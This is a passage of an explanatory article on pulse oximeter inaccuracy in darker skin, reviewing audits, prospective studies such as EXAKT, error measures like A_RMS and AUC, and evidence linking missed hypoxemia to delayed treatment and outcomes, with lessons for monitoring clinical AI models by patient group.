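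The Veterans data provide a more direct check. The median SaO2 was almost the same in both groups, 94.3% in Black patients and 94.0% in White patients, but the median SpO2 was 97% in Black patients and 95% in White patients. On average, the oximeters read 4.0 points too high in Black patients and 2.3 points too high in White patients. The lowest quarter of SaO2 values fell at or below 89.0% in Black patients and 89.9% in White patients, so very low values were slightly more common in Black patients. This difference in prevalence could explain some of the 4-point gap in occult hypoxemia, but not the difference in average error.

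### Who has blood drawn

Another weakness is that the audits include only patients whose doctors ordered a blood gas, the reference standard. Doctors order it for reasons connected to the patient's condition or to the oximeter reading being audited, a problem called selective verification. On the Veterans wards, staff obtained fewer than two blood gases for every 1,000 patient-days with an oximeter reading.

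Selective verification makes the absolute rates hard to generalize. If doctors draw blood when they suspect that the oximeter is wrong, the audit will find more errors than a random sample would. Valbuena and colleagues acknowledge this but also estimate that the racial gap produced 573,000 additional instances of occult hypoxemia in Black patients over the seven years. They applied the rates from paired readings to all 54 million reassuring readings in Black and White patients, nearly all of which had no paired blood gas. The estimate is best read as an illustration of scale, because it would fall to about 140,000 if the gap in those unpaired readings were 1 percentage point instead of 4.

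The gap between Black and White patients is harder to attribute to selection. Valbuena and colleagues argue that selection could create it only if doctors were better at recognizing occult hypoxemia in Black patients and ordered fewer but better-aimed tests for them. They know of no evidence for this. Doctors did order slightly fewer tests for Black patients, 1.5 per 1,000 monitored days compared with 1.7 for White patients.

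If doctors had drawn blood equally often from both groups, and every additional sample from a Black patient had been normal, a rough calculation puts the rate in Black patients at about 17.3% instead of 19.6%, still above 15.6%. The calculation doesn't account for timing. Doctors might order similar numbers of tests but wait until Black patients look sicker, and the records aren't enough to rule that out.

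### Time gaps and unknown devices

The most detailed criticism came from Masimo, an oximeter manufacturer. In *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (2022), Barker and Wilson, the company's chief science officer and chief medical officer, objected that the audits paired readings up to 10 minutes apart, although under the international standard an SpO2 reading is no longer current after 30 seconds. They also pointed out that most audits ignored carboxyhemoglobin and methemoglobin, and that most pooled different devices without knowing which were in use.

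The delay certainly adds error, but it would produce a racial gap only if oxygen levels changed differently in Black patients between the two measurements. Valbuena and colleagues tested this by narrowing the window:

| Longest time between readings | Pairs | Gap between Black and White patients (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 24,009 | 4.0 points (2.7–5.3) |
| 5 minutes | 12,603 | 3.7 points (2.0–5.5) |
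| 2 minutes | 5,305 | 4.6 points (1.9–7.2) |

The gap did not shrink, even in the last group, where half the pairs had readings no more than a minute apart. But the stricter window excluded more than three-quarters of the data and doubled the width of the interval around the estimate.

The objection about abnormal hemoglobin applies to the Veterans study, which lacked measurements of it, but not to the 2020 audit, which required both values.

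Because the records don't name the devices, neither audit can show which oximeter models are at fault, which a hospital needs to know before replacing any. The missing names also leave open another explanation for the gap. Black patients might be concentrated in hospitals that bought worse oximeters, and pooled data would then show a gap even if skin tone affected none of the devices. That cannot explain the Michigan result, which came from a single hospital, and adjusting for differences between hospitals hardly changed the Veterans result.

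Barker and Wilson argue that Masimo's pulse oximeters do not have a skin-tone bias. They reviewed tests in which 39 Black and 36 White volunteers breathed air low in oxygen. The company's sensor read 0.20 percentage points too low in Black volunteers and 0.05 too low in White ones. Occult hypoxemia, as Sjoding and colleagues had defined it, never occurred in the Black volunteers. This is good evidence about one sensor on healthy people in a laboratory. However, the company ran the tests itself, and Barker and Wilson accept that the results do not reflect clinical conditions.

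In *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, Marlar, Knabe and colleagues (2024) examined Masimo's technology in patients at a California hospital. They used 4,030 paired readings from 579 people who had taken part in trials sponsored by the company. The oximeters read 0.55 points too high in Black patients and 0.17 points too low in White patients, a gap the researchers did not find clinically significant.

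There were too few cases of occult hypoxemia to tell whether its rate differed between groups. It occurred in only 20 readings (0.5%), partly because most of these patients were well oxygenated. Black patients contributed 303 readings, which would include one or two cases at the overall rate and only four or five at three times that rate. Marlar and colleagues did not compare the groups statistically.

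### Race in place of skin tone

Hospitals record race but seldom skin tone, so the audits used race as a proxy, though the two match only loosely. Staff in the California trials had graded patients' skin on a scale where 10 is the darkest. Black patients ranged from 1 to 9, with a median of 6, and White patients from 1 to 6, with a median of 2.

Martin and colleagues point out that if skin tone causes the error, this overlap should make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose occult hypoxemia truly affects 15% of people with dark skin and 4% of people with light skin, and 30% of the Black patients have fairly light skin. The audited rate for Black patients would then be 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 4, or 11.7%.

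But race may also be associated with things other than skin tone that affect the reading, such as anemia or where staff attach the sensor. Critics of another large audit raised sensor placement and nail polish. Its researchers replied in *Self reported Race Ethnicity and Occult Hypoxemia* that they had no data suggesting that either differed between groups. It is reasonable to assume that neither did, but the researchers had not tested this.

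Studies that classify people by skin tone avoid the problem. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) analyzed OpenOximetry, a public collection of oximeter data. Occult hypoxemia, defined there as an SaO2 below 90% with an SpO2 of 90% or more, occurred in 18.9% of observations in people with dark skin, 6.2% with medium skin and 6.6% with light skin. After adjustment, the odds were about three times as high for dark skin as for light skin. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a British study, also found that oximeters missed low oxygen more often in people with darker skin. Both studies found bias in the same direction as the 2020 audit, which used race, even though race is a poor label for an individual's skin tone.

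### Why the audit was cheap

Sjoding told Malcom that he first ran the analysis while he was caring for patients in intensive care, and that the next day he began to rethink how he managed them. The multicenter data were several years old by then, and anyone with the same question could have used them earlier. Students can now do this kind of audit. According to Respiratory Therapy, Patwari, who teaches at Washington University in St. Louis, has a class analyze intensive-care data for racial bias in oximeters, and a research paper came partly from that work.

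The audit cost little mainly because hospitals had already paid for the reference standard. Doctors ordered the blood gases to treat patients, and the results stayed in the record. Each result was available soon after the blood draw, as a percentage that an analyst could subtract directly from the SpO2, and both readings were timestamped. Analysts checking a clinical AI model often have no such measurement to compare it with. Doctors also broadly agreed that an SaO2 below 88% called for action, so analysts didn't have to invent a definition of failure.

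Sjoding and colleagues needed only the oximeter reading that the nurse had seen, the blood test result and the patient's race, so they could make the comparison without the manufacturers' help or any knowledge of how the oximeters calculated their readings. Race was a rough indicator of skin tone, but it was recorded for enough patients to be usable.

The records did not include the oximeter model or the patient's skin tone, which would have answered the main objections. A hospital can record the model automatically if its monitors send a device identifier with each reading. With that field, the same analysis could show which oximeters to replace.

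## Choosing an error measure and testing the finding prospectively

A prospective study is planned before anyone collects the data, so researchers can record the oximeter model and each patient's skin tone, which the hospital records lacked. They must also choose how to summarize thousands of errors, and some common summaries hide the gap in accuracy between skin tones.

### Bias, precision and A_RMS

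Each paired reading gives one error, e = SpO2 − SaO2. The average of these errors is the measurement bias, b. Their standard deviation, s, is confusingly called precision, although a larger s means a less precise device. A_RMS is the square root of the average squared error.

The formula given earlier for A_RMS follows from simple algebra. Write each error as b + d, where d is its distance from the average error. Then

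e² = b² + 2bd + d²

Now average each term over all the readings. The first is the same for every reading, so it stays b². The second disappears, because distances above and below an average cancel out. The third becomes s², the average squared distance from the mean. So

A_RMS² = b² + s²

Squaring removes the sign of the bias, so a device that reads 1 point too high gets the same A_RMS as one that reads 1 point too low. Squaring also increases the larger term's share of the sum. If the scatter is 2.5 points, s² is 6.25, and a bias of 1 point adds only 1 to it.

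### Why one point matters

Suppose a patient's SaO2 is 90%, the oximeter's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and staff act only when it shows 94% or less.

| Bias (points) | A_RMS (points) | Readings above 94% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.7 | 2.3% |
| 0 | 2.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 11.5% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 21.2% |

With no bias, a reading of 94% is 4 points, or 1.6 standard deviations, above the average reading, and 5.5% of a normal distribution lies beyond that. With a bias of 1 point, it is only 3 points, or 1.2 standard deviations, above the average, and the share beyond it rises to 11.5%. The number of missed cases doubles, while A_RMS hardly changes. The devices in the first and third rows have the same A_RMS, but the third misses five times as many cases as the first.

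The effect of that one point depends on the cut-off. If staff acted at 96%, the share of missed cases would rise from 0.8% to 2.3%, which almost triples it but adds only 1.5 missed cases per 100. At a cut-off of 92%, the share would rise from 21% to 34%, a much smaller relative increase that adds 13 missed cases per 100.

A_RMS and bias can rank groups differently. *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled A_RMS of 3.96 points for light skin, 4.71 for medium and 4.15 for dark. By A_RMS, oximeters do worst in medium skin, but medium skin had the smallest pooled bias, 0.27 points, and dark skin had the largest, 1.27.

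### The EXAKT study

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, the British study also called EXAKT, appeared in the BMJ in January 2026. The researchers tested five models of inexpensive fingertip oximeter that the National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to COVID-19 patients for home use. Between June 2022 and August 2024 they recruited 903 adults on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units, deliberately including more people with dark skin than a random sample would.

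Every patient already had an arterial catheter. Before a routine blood sample, a member of the clinical team put two of the study oximeters on fingers of the same hand, let the readings settle, recorded them and immediately drew the blood. Staff repeated this over 24 hours. The 5,656 blood samples yielded 11,018 paired readings.

This design addresses the main objections to the records audits. The two measurements were nearly simultaneous, and the researchers knew which device had produced each reading. Selective verification was also less of a problem because a separate hospital oximeter guided each patient's care, so a reassuring reading on a study device could not lead anyone to skip the blood test.

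### Measuring skin tone

The EXAKT researchers also measured skin tone directly. They used a spectrophotometer, a handheld instrument that measures the color of light reflected from the skin. Two of its values are L*, which runs from dark to light, and b*, which describes how yellow the skin is. Together they give the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*)

Lighter skin has a higher angle. An L* of 65 with a b* of 15 gives 45°, which counts as light, and an L* of 35 with the same b* gives −45°, which counts as dark. EXAKT had 111 patients at 41° or above and 150 below −30°. It mostly compares a typical light-skinned patient at 46° with a typical dark-skinned patient at −44°.

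The researchers took four readings from the back of each patient's hand and calculated the angle from the median L* and b*. The typical standard error was 3°, which is small compared with the 90° difference between the two reference patients. Poor circulation probably did not distort the angle, because it leaves out a*, a measure of redness that changes with blood flow. The main weakness is that skin color on the back of the hand may not match that of the fingertip.

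Earlier studies mostly judged skin tone by a person's ethnicity or by having an observer use a color chart. Of the 44 studies Martin and colleagues reviewed, only one clinical study had measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer. They cite evidence that the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), gives invalid results for 40% to 60% of people. Room lighting can change the apparent colors of the skin and the chart differently, and two observers may see different colors.

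### What the five oximeters missed

All five models gave higher readings in darker skin. At the same SaO2, the reading averaged 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for the dark-skinned reference patient than for the light-skinned one, depending on the model.

The NHS had told patients at home to seek medical help at an SpO2 of 94% or less and to go to an emergency department at 92% or less. The researchers therefore counted how often each device missed an SaO2 of 92% or less at those two cut-offs. At the 94% cut-off, the false negative rate ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% in light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% in dark skin. The rate rose with darker skin for every device at both cut-offs.

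The worst device missed 26.9% of cases in light skin and 62.2% in dark skin. It had the widest difference of the five, 35.3 percentage points, but the smallest ratio, 2.3, so someone choosing on the ratio alone would pick it. The device that missed only 1.2% of cases in light skin missed at least six times that share in dark skin, but the difference was about 7 points.

False positive rates, by contrast, fell as skin got darker, so light-skinned patients got more false alarms, which can lead to oxygen treatment they don't need. An upward shift in readings would have this effect, because fewer patients with enough oxygen would trigger a warning. But the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve also tended to be lower in darker skin, which a uniform shift would not cause.

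Missed cases of severe low oxygen (SaO2 below 88% with SpO2 above 92%) also tended to be more common with darker skin, but there were too few such samples for a precise estimate.

### Why A_RMS showed no pattern

EXAKT found no consistent relationship between A_RMS and skin tone, partly because scatter dominated A_RMS, as in the worked example. The other reason is that the bias changed with saturation. All five oximeters read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high. An upward shift in readings from patients with dark skin therefore increased the error at low saturations but reduced it at high saturations, where most readings fell.

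An invented example shows how this can reverse the ranking. Suppose 84% of readings come from well-oxygenated patients, for whom the device reads 2 points too low on light skin and 1 point too low on dark skin. The other 16% come from patients with an SaO2 of 90%, for whom it reads 1 point too high on light skin and 2 points too high on dark skin. The scatter is 2.5 points in every group.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
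|---|---|---|
| Average bias | −1.5 points | −0.5 points |
| A_RMS | 3.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Low-oxygen cases shown as above 94% | 11.5% | 21.2% |

Both overall figures suggest that the device works better in dark skin, although it misses almost twice as many cases there.

Average bias can give a similar impression in real patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) summarizes EquiOx, a study of 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco that also used a spectrophotometer. The median reading was 1.7 points too low overall, and too low in every skin-tone group. After adjustment, readings were still about 0.5 points higher in dark skin than in light skin, slightly below the range in EXAKT. One reading in five was too high, and these overestimates were more likely in patients with dark skin, weak blood flow or hypoxemia,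 for whom they were most dangerous.

### How far the EXAKT results apply

All the patients in EXAKT were critically ill, but the devices are meant for home use. Poor blood flow to the fingers, common in intensive care, makes the skin-tone error worse, so the gap may be smaller at home. The researchers did not test the more expensive oximeters attached to hospital monitors. Very low saturations were rare. The paper's table lists 1.7% of blood samples below 88% after rounding, and its discussion gives 3%. The study is therefore most informative about mildly to moderately low oxygen, the range in which a home user has to decide whether to seek help.

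### Predicting missed cases from the errors

Benner and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction, calculating missed cases from published errors. They used an average error of 1.16 points with a scatter of 4.48 for Black patients, and 0.44 with a scatter of 3.80 for White patients. For any displayed SpO2, the chance that SaO2 is below 88% is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean, where

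z = (SpO2 − 88 − b) ÷ s

At an SpO2 of 94%, z is 1.08 for Black patients and 1.46 for White patients, which gives the 14% and 7% mentioned earlier.

The formula can also separate the effects of bias and scatter. If White patients had the larger bias but kept their own scatter, their 7% would rise to about 10%, or to about 11% if they had the larger scatter instead. The extra scatter in Black patients therefore matters as much as the extra bias. The researchers suggest that melanin itself adds scatter because it is clumped in the skin, so a slight movement of the sensor changes how much melanin the light passes through.

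Over the whole range from 92% to 100%, the model predicts 2.1 times as much occult hypoxemia in Black patients as in White patients. The ratio in the meta-analysis that supplied the errors was 1.84. This agreement supports the arithmetic by showing that errors of this size are enough to roughly double the missed cases. It is weaker evidence that melanin causes the errors, because patients were grouped by race, not skin tone.

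The model predicts that an oximeter unaffected by melanin would reduce occult hypoxemia by 83% in Black patients and 65% in White patients. Benner and colleagues derived these figures by drawing a straight line through two points, one for each race, and extending it to skin with no melanin. A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so the data cannot show whether the relationship is linear. The model also applies the same bias at every saturation, which does not match the EXAKT results. In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study, skin-tone bias was no longer evident with a laser oximeter, as the model would predict.

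### Studies that found no effect

Nine of the 18 prospective clinical studies that Martin and colleagues reviewed found no inaccuracy related to skin tone, but several of those nine had little chance of detecting any.

The largest of these studies, *A multicentre prospective observational study comparing arterial blood gas values* (Pilcher, Ploen and colleagues, 2020), included 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand, most of them outpatients. All 35 patients with an SaO2 below 90% had an SpO2 below 92%, so the oximeters missed nobody with low oxygen at that cut-off. But only one of the 400 had type V skin on the Fitzpatrick scale and none had type VI, so the result is reassuring for people with light and medium skin and gives almost no information about people with dark skin.

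Another study in the review tested 100 critically ill patients who all had dark skin, so it had no light-skinned patients for comparison, and most SaO2 values were above 95%. A third study, in a US emergency department, found no difference in bias among 295 adults, but the oximeter had trouble getting a stable signal in 32% of people with dark skin, compared with 11% of those with light skin. A study that counts only successful readings would miss these failures.

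More recent null results are harder to dismiss. In April 2026, Masimo announced the findings of NeoPODS, a study of its own oximeter in newborns in intensive care. The US National Institutes of Health funded the study, and university doctors led it. They measured skin color objectively and matched each blood sample with the average SpO2 over the preceding 30 seconds. The oximeter read 0.98 points too low on average, with no clinically meaningful difference by skin tone. The only case of occult hypoxemia was in a baby in the lightest skin category.

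That last finding rests on only 136 paired readings from 70 babies, 40% of whom were Black. If Black babies also supplied 40% of the readings, they had about 54. Finding no missed cases in 54 readings is compatible with a true rate of up to 6% or 7%, so the study is better evidence about average bias than about missed cases.

The same applies to INSPIRE, a feasibility study of Masimo's oximeter in 50 critically ill adults. Sleep Review reports an A_RMS of 1.47 points and no occult hypoxemia. Those are good results, but 50 patients are too few to compare rates of a rare event between groups. A follow-up trial with 502 patients is planned.

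Other prospective studies did find an effect. The laser study describes 2025 research on 320 children having heart procedures, in which two manufacturers' oximeters had larger positive errors, more scatter and more occult hypoxemia in darker skin. *Utility of Skin Tone on Pulse Oximetry in Critically Ill Patients* (Hao, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) also found differences in performance, especially in darker skin. Together, the studies suggest that the error is real but varies considerably between devices, and that some oximeters may have very little.

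### Measuring error where someone acts

The right error measure depends on the decision the reading informs. Sleep clinics, for instance, often count a breathing event only if SpO2 drops by at least a set amount. An oximeter that always read 2 points too high would still show the full drop, but one whose overestimate grew as oxygen fell would show a smaller drop, and some events would not be counted.

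*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, compared breathing events detected from airflow with those that also met an oxygen criterion. Oxygen-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer of the airflow events in Black participants than in White participants. Oximeter error could explain the difference, but so could smaller true drops in oxygen among Black participants.

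The usual overall measure of a clinical AI model's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Like A_RMS, it can hide a shift that affects decisions. Suppose a deterioration alert goes off at a score of 55, scores in every group have a standard deviation of 10, and the model gives everyone in group B a score 5 points lower than an equally sick patient in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
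|---|---|---|
| Average score, patients who get worse | 60 | 55 |
| Average score, patients who stay stable | 40 | 35 |
| Area under the curve within the group | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False negative rate at 55 | 31% | 50% |
| False positive rate at 55 | 7% | 2% |

The model ranks patients equally well within both groups, so the area under the ROC curve is identical. But it misses half of the group B patients who get worse, compared with under a third in group A. As with the oximeters, the group with more missed cases also has fewer false alarms, so staff who judge the model by false alarms might think it works better for group B.

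The monitoring team should measure such a model's error separately for each group, at the threshold where staff make a decision, rather than rely on one overall measure. The team should use the hospital's own alert setting, since a developer may have tested a different one, and repeat the analysis if the hospital changes it. If a model shows a score without an alert, the team first has to find out which scores lead staff to act. If staff respond to a rise in the score, the team should check whether the model detects rises equally well in each group.

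This approach needs more data than an overall score because only patients who have the condition count toward the false negative rate. Of the 5,656 blood samples in EXAKT, only 891 had an SaO2 of 92% or less. Each oximeter model was tested on 273 to 427 of them, and perhaps 45 to 60 of those came from patients with dark skin. EXAKT got usable estimates by fitting a curve across the full range of skin tones instead of counting missed cases within each category. A hospital comparing separate patient groups often can't do that, so before it starts it should estimate how many patients in the smallest group will have the condition.

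## Tracing a reading error to treatment and outcomes

A falsely high reading harms a patient when it leads staff to withhold or delay care they would otherwise have given, such as oxygen, and the patient gets worse as a result. The accuracy studies establish only that readings can be falsely high. Such an error doesn't always lead to harm, because a nurse may notice that a patient is struggling to breathe whatever the screen shows, and some treatments can safely wait an hour.

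### Late treatment for COVID-19

COVID-19 treatment guidelines set a fixed oxygen threshold, which made it easier to link oximeter readings to treatment decisions. In *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment* (2022), Fawzy, Wu and colleagues studied 7,126 patients in the Johns Hopkins hospital system. They assumed that staff recognized a patient's eligibility for treatment once SpO2 fell to 94% or the patient started on oxygen. Most patients had no blood gas measurement to show when SaO2 had reached 94%, so the team modeled the oximeter's error using 1,216 patients with paired readings, then estimated SaO2 in other patients.

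In 1,903 patients, estimated SaO2 fell to 94% or less before staff recognized their eligibility. Among patients still waiting, staff recognized eligibility at a 29% lower rate for Black patients than for White patients (hazard ratio 0.71), and at a 23% lower rate for Hispanic patients. Staff never recognized the eligibility of 451 patients, 247 of them Black. Among the rest, Black patients waited a median of 1.0 hour longer than White patients (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 1.9).

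Part of that delay follows from the method. Suppose the model subtracts 2 points from a Black patient's reading and 1 point from a White patient's. The Black patient then becomes eligible at a displayed 96% and the White patient at 95%, so the Black patient's reading has further to fall before it reaches 94%. The study expresses a known error as hours of delay but doesn't show that anyone received treatment late.

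*Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead used measured SaO2 from a network of 186 US hospitals. The main analysis covered 8,635 patients who arrived with an SpO2 of at least 94% without extra oxygen and had at least one paired SpO2 and SaO2 reading. A need for treatment counted as missed if the patient's first SaO2 was below 94% while SpO2 was 94% or higher. The odds of a missed need were 1.46 times as high in Black patients as in White patients, and 1.18 times as high in Hispanic patients as in White patients.

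Patients with a hidden need received the antiviral remdesivir or the steroid dexamethasone after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for patients whose SpO2 and SaO2 were both below 94%. After adjustment, patients with a hidden need started treatment at a 10% lower rate (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%).

Both groups were short of oxygen, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the wrong reading. But patients with two low values were probably sicker, and doctors may have treated them sooner for that reason. The main model of treatment time did not adjust for severity. Adding blood pressure and temperature to the model left the result unchanged, which slightly reduces this concern.

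A hidden need appeared to slow treatment, and the delay did not clearly differ by race. Black patients were more likely to have a hidden need, but more than 43% of the patients who had one were White, so a more accurate oximeter would help White patients too.

Sudat and colleagues (2023), in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximeter Device Inaccuracy and Estimated Clinical Impact*, estimated larger effects at a California health system, where oximeters overestimated oxygen by 1 percentage point more in Black patients than in White patients. Among 8,735 people who came to emergency departments with COVID-19, they linked that extra point to a 3.1-percentage-point lower chance of admission and a 4.5-percentage-point lower chance of receiving oxygen. They also linked it to delays of 37 minutes for dexamethasone and 279 minutes for oxygen. The 279-minute figure deserves some caution, because doctors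 give dexamethasone mainly to COVID-19 patients who need oxygen, and it is hard to see why the same error would delay oxygen seven times as long.

### How much oxygen patients receive

Intensive care staff adjust oxygen throughout the day based on the pulse oximeter reading, so a falsely high reading should lead them to give less. In *Assessment of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Oxygen Supplementation Among Patients*, Gottlieb, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) examined 3,069 patients given oxygen through a nasal cannula, a thin tube under the nose. After statistical adjustment, Black patients received 0.29 liters a minute less than White patients (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.46).

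The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference operates through an intermediate step, in this case the gap between each patient's average SpO2 and average SaO2. This gap accounted for 0.16 liters a minute, about half of the difference in oxygen flow. Once they controlled for the gap, race was no longer significantly associated with oxygen flow.

With only 207 Black patients, though, the study could easily have missed a remaining difference with another cause. Mediation analysis also assumes that nothing else affects both the reading error and the oxygen dose. Poor circulation might affect both, and the team could adjust for it only roughly, based on whether patients received drugs that support blood pressure. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Racial Disparities in Care Tied to Differences in Pulse Oximeter Performance* (2022) acknowledges that the data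 came from a single institution. Leo Celi, the senior researcher, adds that AI trained on such records could perpetuate the disparity. For example, a model trained on these patients' oxygen doses might learn to give Black patients less oxygen.

*Clinician behavior when skin tone affects test results* (Alsan, Einav and colleagues, 2026) compared Black and White patients who had the same SpO2, using 3.5 million emergency department visits in the Veterans Health Administration. If doctors relied only on the reading, they would treat the two groups alike, but if they also noticed how ill each patient looked, they should treat Black patients more often, because Black patients have lower true oxygen levels on average at the same reading.

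Black patients received less follow-up care, including less supplemental oxygen, according to Stanford Health Policy's *How a Biased Medical Device Is Widening the Racial Health Gap*. The oximeter's error can't explain this difference because the patients being compared had the same readings. Doctors may have responded differently to the same reading, or the patients may have differed in ways the analysis did not capture. Either way, a perfect oximeter would probably not make care equal.

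### Missed low oxygen and death

Three studies compared deaths among patients whose low oxygen the oximeter missed with deaths among other patients. The studies used different definitions of a missed case and, more importantly, different comparison groups.

| Study | Missed case | Comparison group | Deaths in missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* | SaO2 below 88%, SpO2 88% or more | SaO2 88% or more | Black patients: 20.6%, compared with 14.7%. White patients: 26.1%, compared with 15.0% |
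| Henry, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Hypoxemia Detection by Pulse Oximetry Across Self-Identified Racial Groups* | SaO2 below 88%, SpO2 92% or more | No missed case | Odds 2.96 times as high in surgical patients (1.20–7.28) and 1.36 times in intensive care (1.03–1.80) |
| Fawzy and colleagues, 2023 | SaO2 below 94%, SpO2 94% or more | SaO2 and SpO2 both below 94% | Odds 0.84 times as high (0.71–1.01) |

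Wong and colleagues had by far the largest sample, 87,971 hospital stays from five databases. But they compared patients whose low oxygen the oximeter missed with patients who had adequate oxygen. Low oxygen is dangerous, and a sign of serious illness, even when the oximeter detects it. To isolate the effect of the wrong reading, researchers need a comparison group with equally low oxygen and a correct reading.

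The 2023 study by Fawzy and colleagues comes closest to that, and it found no increase in deaths. It used a milder threshold, so it doesn't establish what happens to patients with an SaO2 below 88%. The odds of readmission within 30 days were 2.41 times as high after a hidden need for treatment (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 4.18). However, their reported rates imply only about 75 readmissions after a hidden need, and they say it is unclear whether late treatment explains the higher odds.

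In the larger study, the patients with missed low oxygen may also have been sicker to begin with. They had worse organ function 24 hours after the blood gas, averaging 7.2 on a 24-point organ failure scale, compared with 6.3 for the others. But their lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen or blood flow, was already higher before the blood gas. Wong and colleagues accept that unnoticed low oxygen may have damaged the organs, and that severe illness may have made the oximeter inaccurate. They adjusted for the organ failure score, but more than half of the patients had no recorded score. They state that the study "was not designed to assess causality."

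Sicker patients usually have more blood drawn, which gives doctors more chances to find a missed case. Illness alone could therefore make missed cases appear linked to death unless the analysis allows for the number of tests. Henry and colleagues had nearly five paired readings per patient, while Wong and colleagues avoided the problem by using only the first blood gas from each hospital stay.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Vanderbilt study finds that the most common oxygen saturation targets* (2022) reports that the common targets appeared equally safe and effective in 2,500 adults on ventilators, judged by days alive and off the ventilator. A pulse oximeter error of a point or two may therefore do little harm to the average ventilated patient, whom staff watch closely. The study does not show that a patient on a general ward is safe with an SaO2 of 85% that is going untreated.

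*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* reviewed most of this evidence in 2024 and found it insufficient for firm conclusions about racial disparities in clinical harm. The studies generally measured how often oximeters missed low oxygen in each group, then separately linked missed cases to outcomes. None of them covered outpatients.

### Patients who never had a blood gas

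Most of the outcome evidence comes from patients whose doctors ordered a blood gas test, and doctors may order the test at different rates for patients of different races. Wong and colleagues found that White patients had at least one blood gas test in 5.6% of hospital encounters, compared with 2.8% for Black patients and 1.9% for Hispanic patients, although the groups had similar heart and lung scores at the time of testing.

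Once the blood gas result comes back, the doctor knows that the oximeter missed the patient's low oxygen and can act. The studies therefore follow patients whose low oxygen was eventually discovered and omit those in whom it never was. Fawzy and colleagues point out that these untested patients might do worse, in which case the studies understate the harm.

To include patients whose arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2) was not measured, Fawzy and colleagues (2022) had to estimate it with a model. Alsan and colleagues included such patients by comparing care at the same oximeter reading, but this comparison cannot show which individual patients had low oxygen.

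### Undercounted breathing events in sleep apnea

The sleep apnea study from Mass General Brigham avoided the need for scarce blood gases by comparing the oximeter with measures that do not use oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* reports a 20% shortfall in Black participants' breathing events in both of the study's large US cohorts when events were counted only if SpO2 dropped by 4%.

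Severity scores based on the heart's response to each event showed no comparable racial difference. This makes it less likely that Black participants had milder breathing disturbances. Their true drops in oxygen could still have been smaller, since the heart's response may not track the size of the drop.

The heart-rate score was associated with cardiovascular events or death among Black participants in both cohorts, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association. This pattern would be expected if the oximeter were losing information. To establish that the heart-rate score predicts better, however, the researchers would need to test the difference between the scores, because one result can be significant and the other non-significant without the two differing significantly.

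An undercount could keep a patient from getting treatment. Medicare and many private insurers accept only the 4% rule as confirmation of sleep apnea, according to Boston University. The university's researchers found no racial difference in diagnosis among the patients they studied. That is compatible with an undercount, which changes a diagnosis only if it brings the count below the threshold. Clinics commonly diagnose sleep apnea from five events an hour, so a 20% undercount would hide the condition in someone with six events an hour (counted as 4.8) but not in someone with 30 (counted as 24).

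### Why death rates would not have exposed the error

A hospital network that compared death rates by race without checking oximeter accuracy could have missed the bias. Among the 8,635 patients in the 2023 COVID-19 study, 41% of Black patients and 48% of White patients died in hospital or went to hospice care, even though oximeter errors concealed the need for treatment more often in Black patients. The Black patients were nearly seven years younger on average, and this age difference could easily have outweighed any harm from the oximeters.

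Even between otherwise identical groups, the signal would be tiny. In the data from Wong and colleagues, the oximeter missed low oxygen in 6.9% of Black patients and 4.9% of White patients, a difference of 2 percentage points. Among Black patients, mortality was 6 points higher in the missed cases than in the others. Assume, generously, that the wrong reading caused that entire excess. The additional missed cases would then raise mortality among Black patients by

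0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points

from a starting level of about 15%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that increase, an analyst would need roughly 1.4 million patients in each group. Detecting the 2-point difference in missed cases would take about 2,200 in each group, all with blood gases. The five databases together had 26,032 Black patients, ample for finding the accuracy gap but far too few for finding its effect on deaths.

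A difference in deaths could come from staffing, late arrival at the hospital, other illnesses or unequal treatment, so it would not have shown that the oximeter was at fault either. Fawzy and colleagues, like the researchers who audited hospital records, did not know which oximeter had produced each reading.

*Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* notes that individual cases in which skin color adversely affected the use of an oximeter are hard to identify, because many factors shape each decision and outcome. It quotes the UK's medicines regulator as stating that it was unaware of any such incident.

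### Accuracy first, then outcomes

A team monitoring any diagnostic tool should start by comparing its accuracy between patient groups. This tests the tool's output directly, needs far fewer patients than a study of deaths, and can begin as soon as the reference results arrive. A clear gap at the threshold where staff act is enough reason to warn users and look for a correction, even without proof of excess deaths. For oximeter error, that proof still does not exist.

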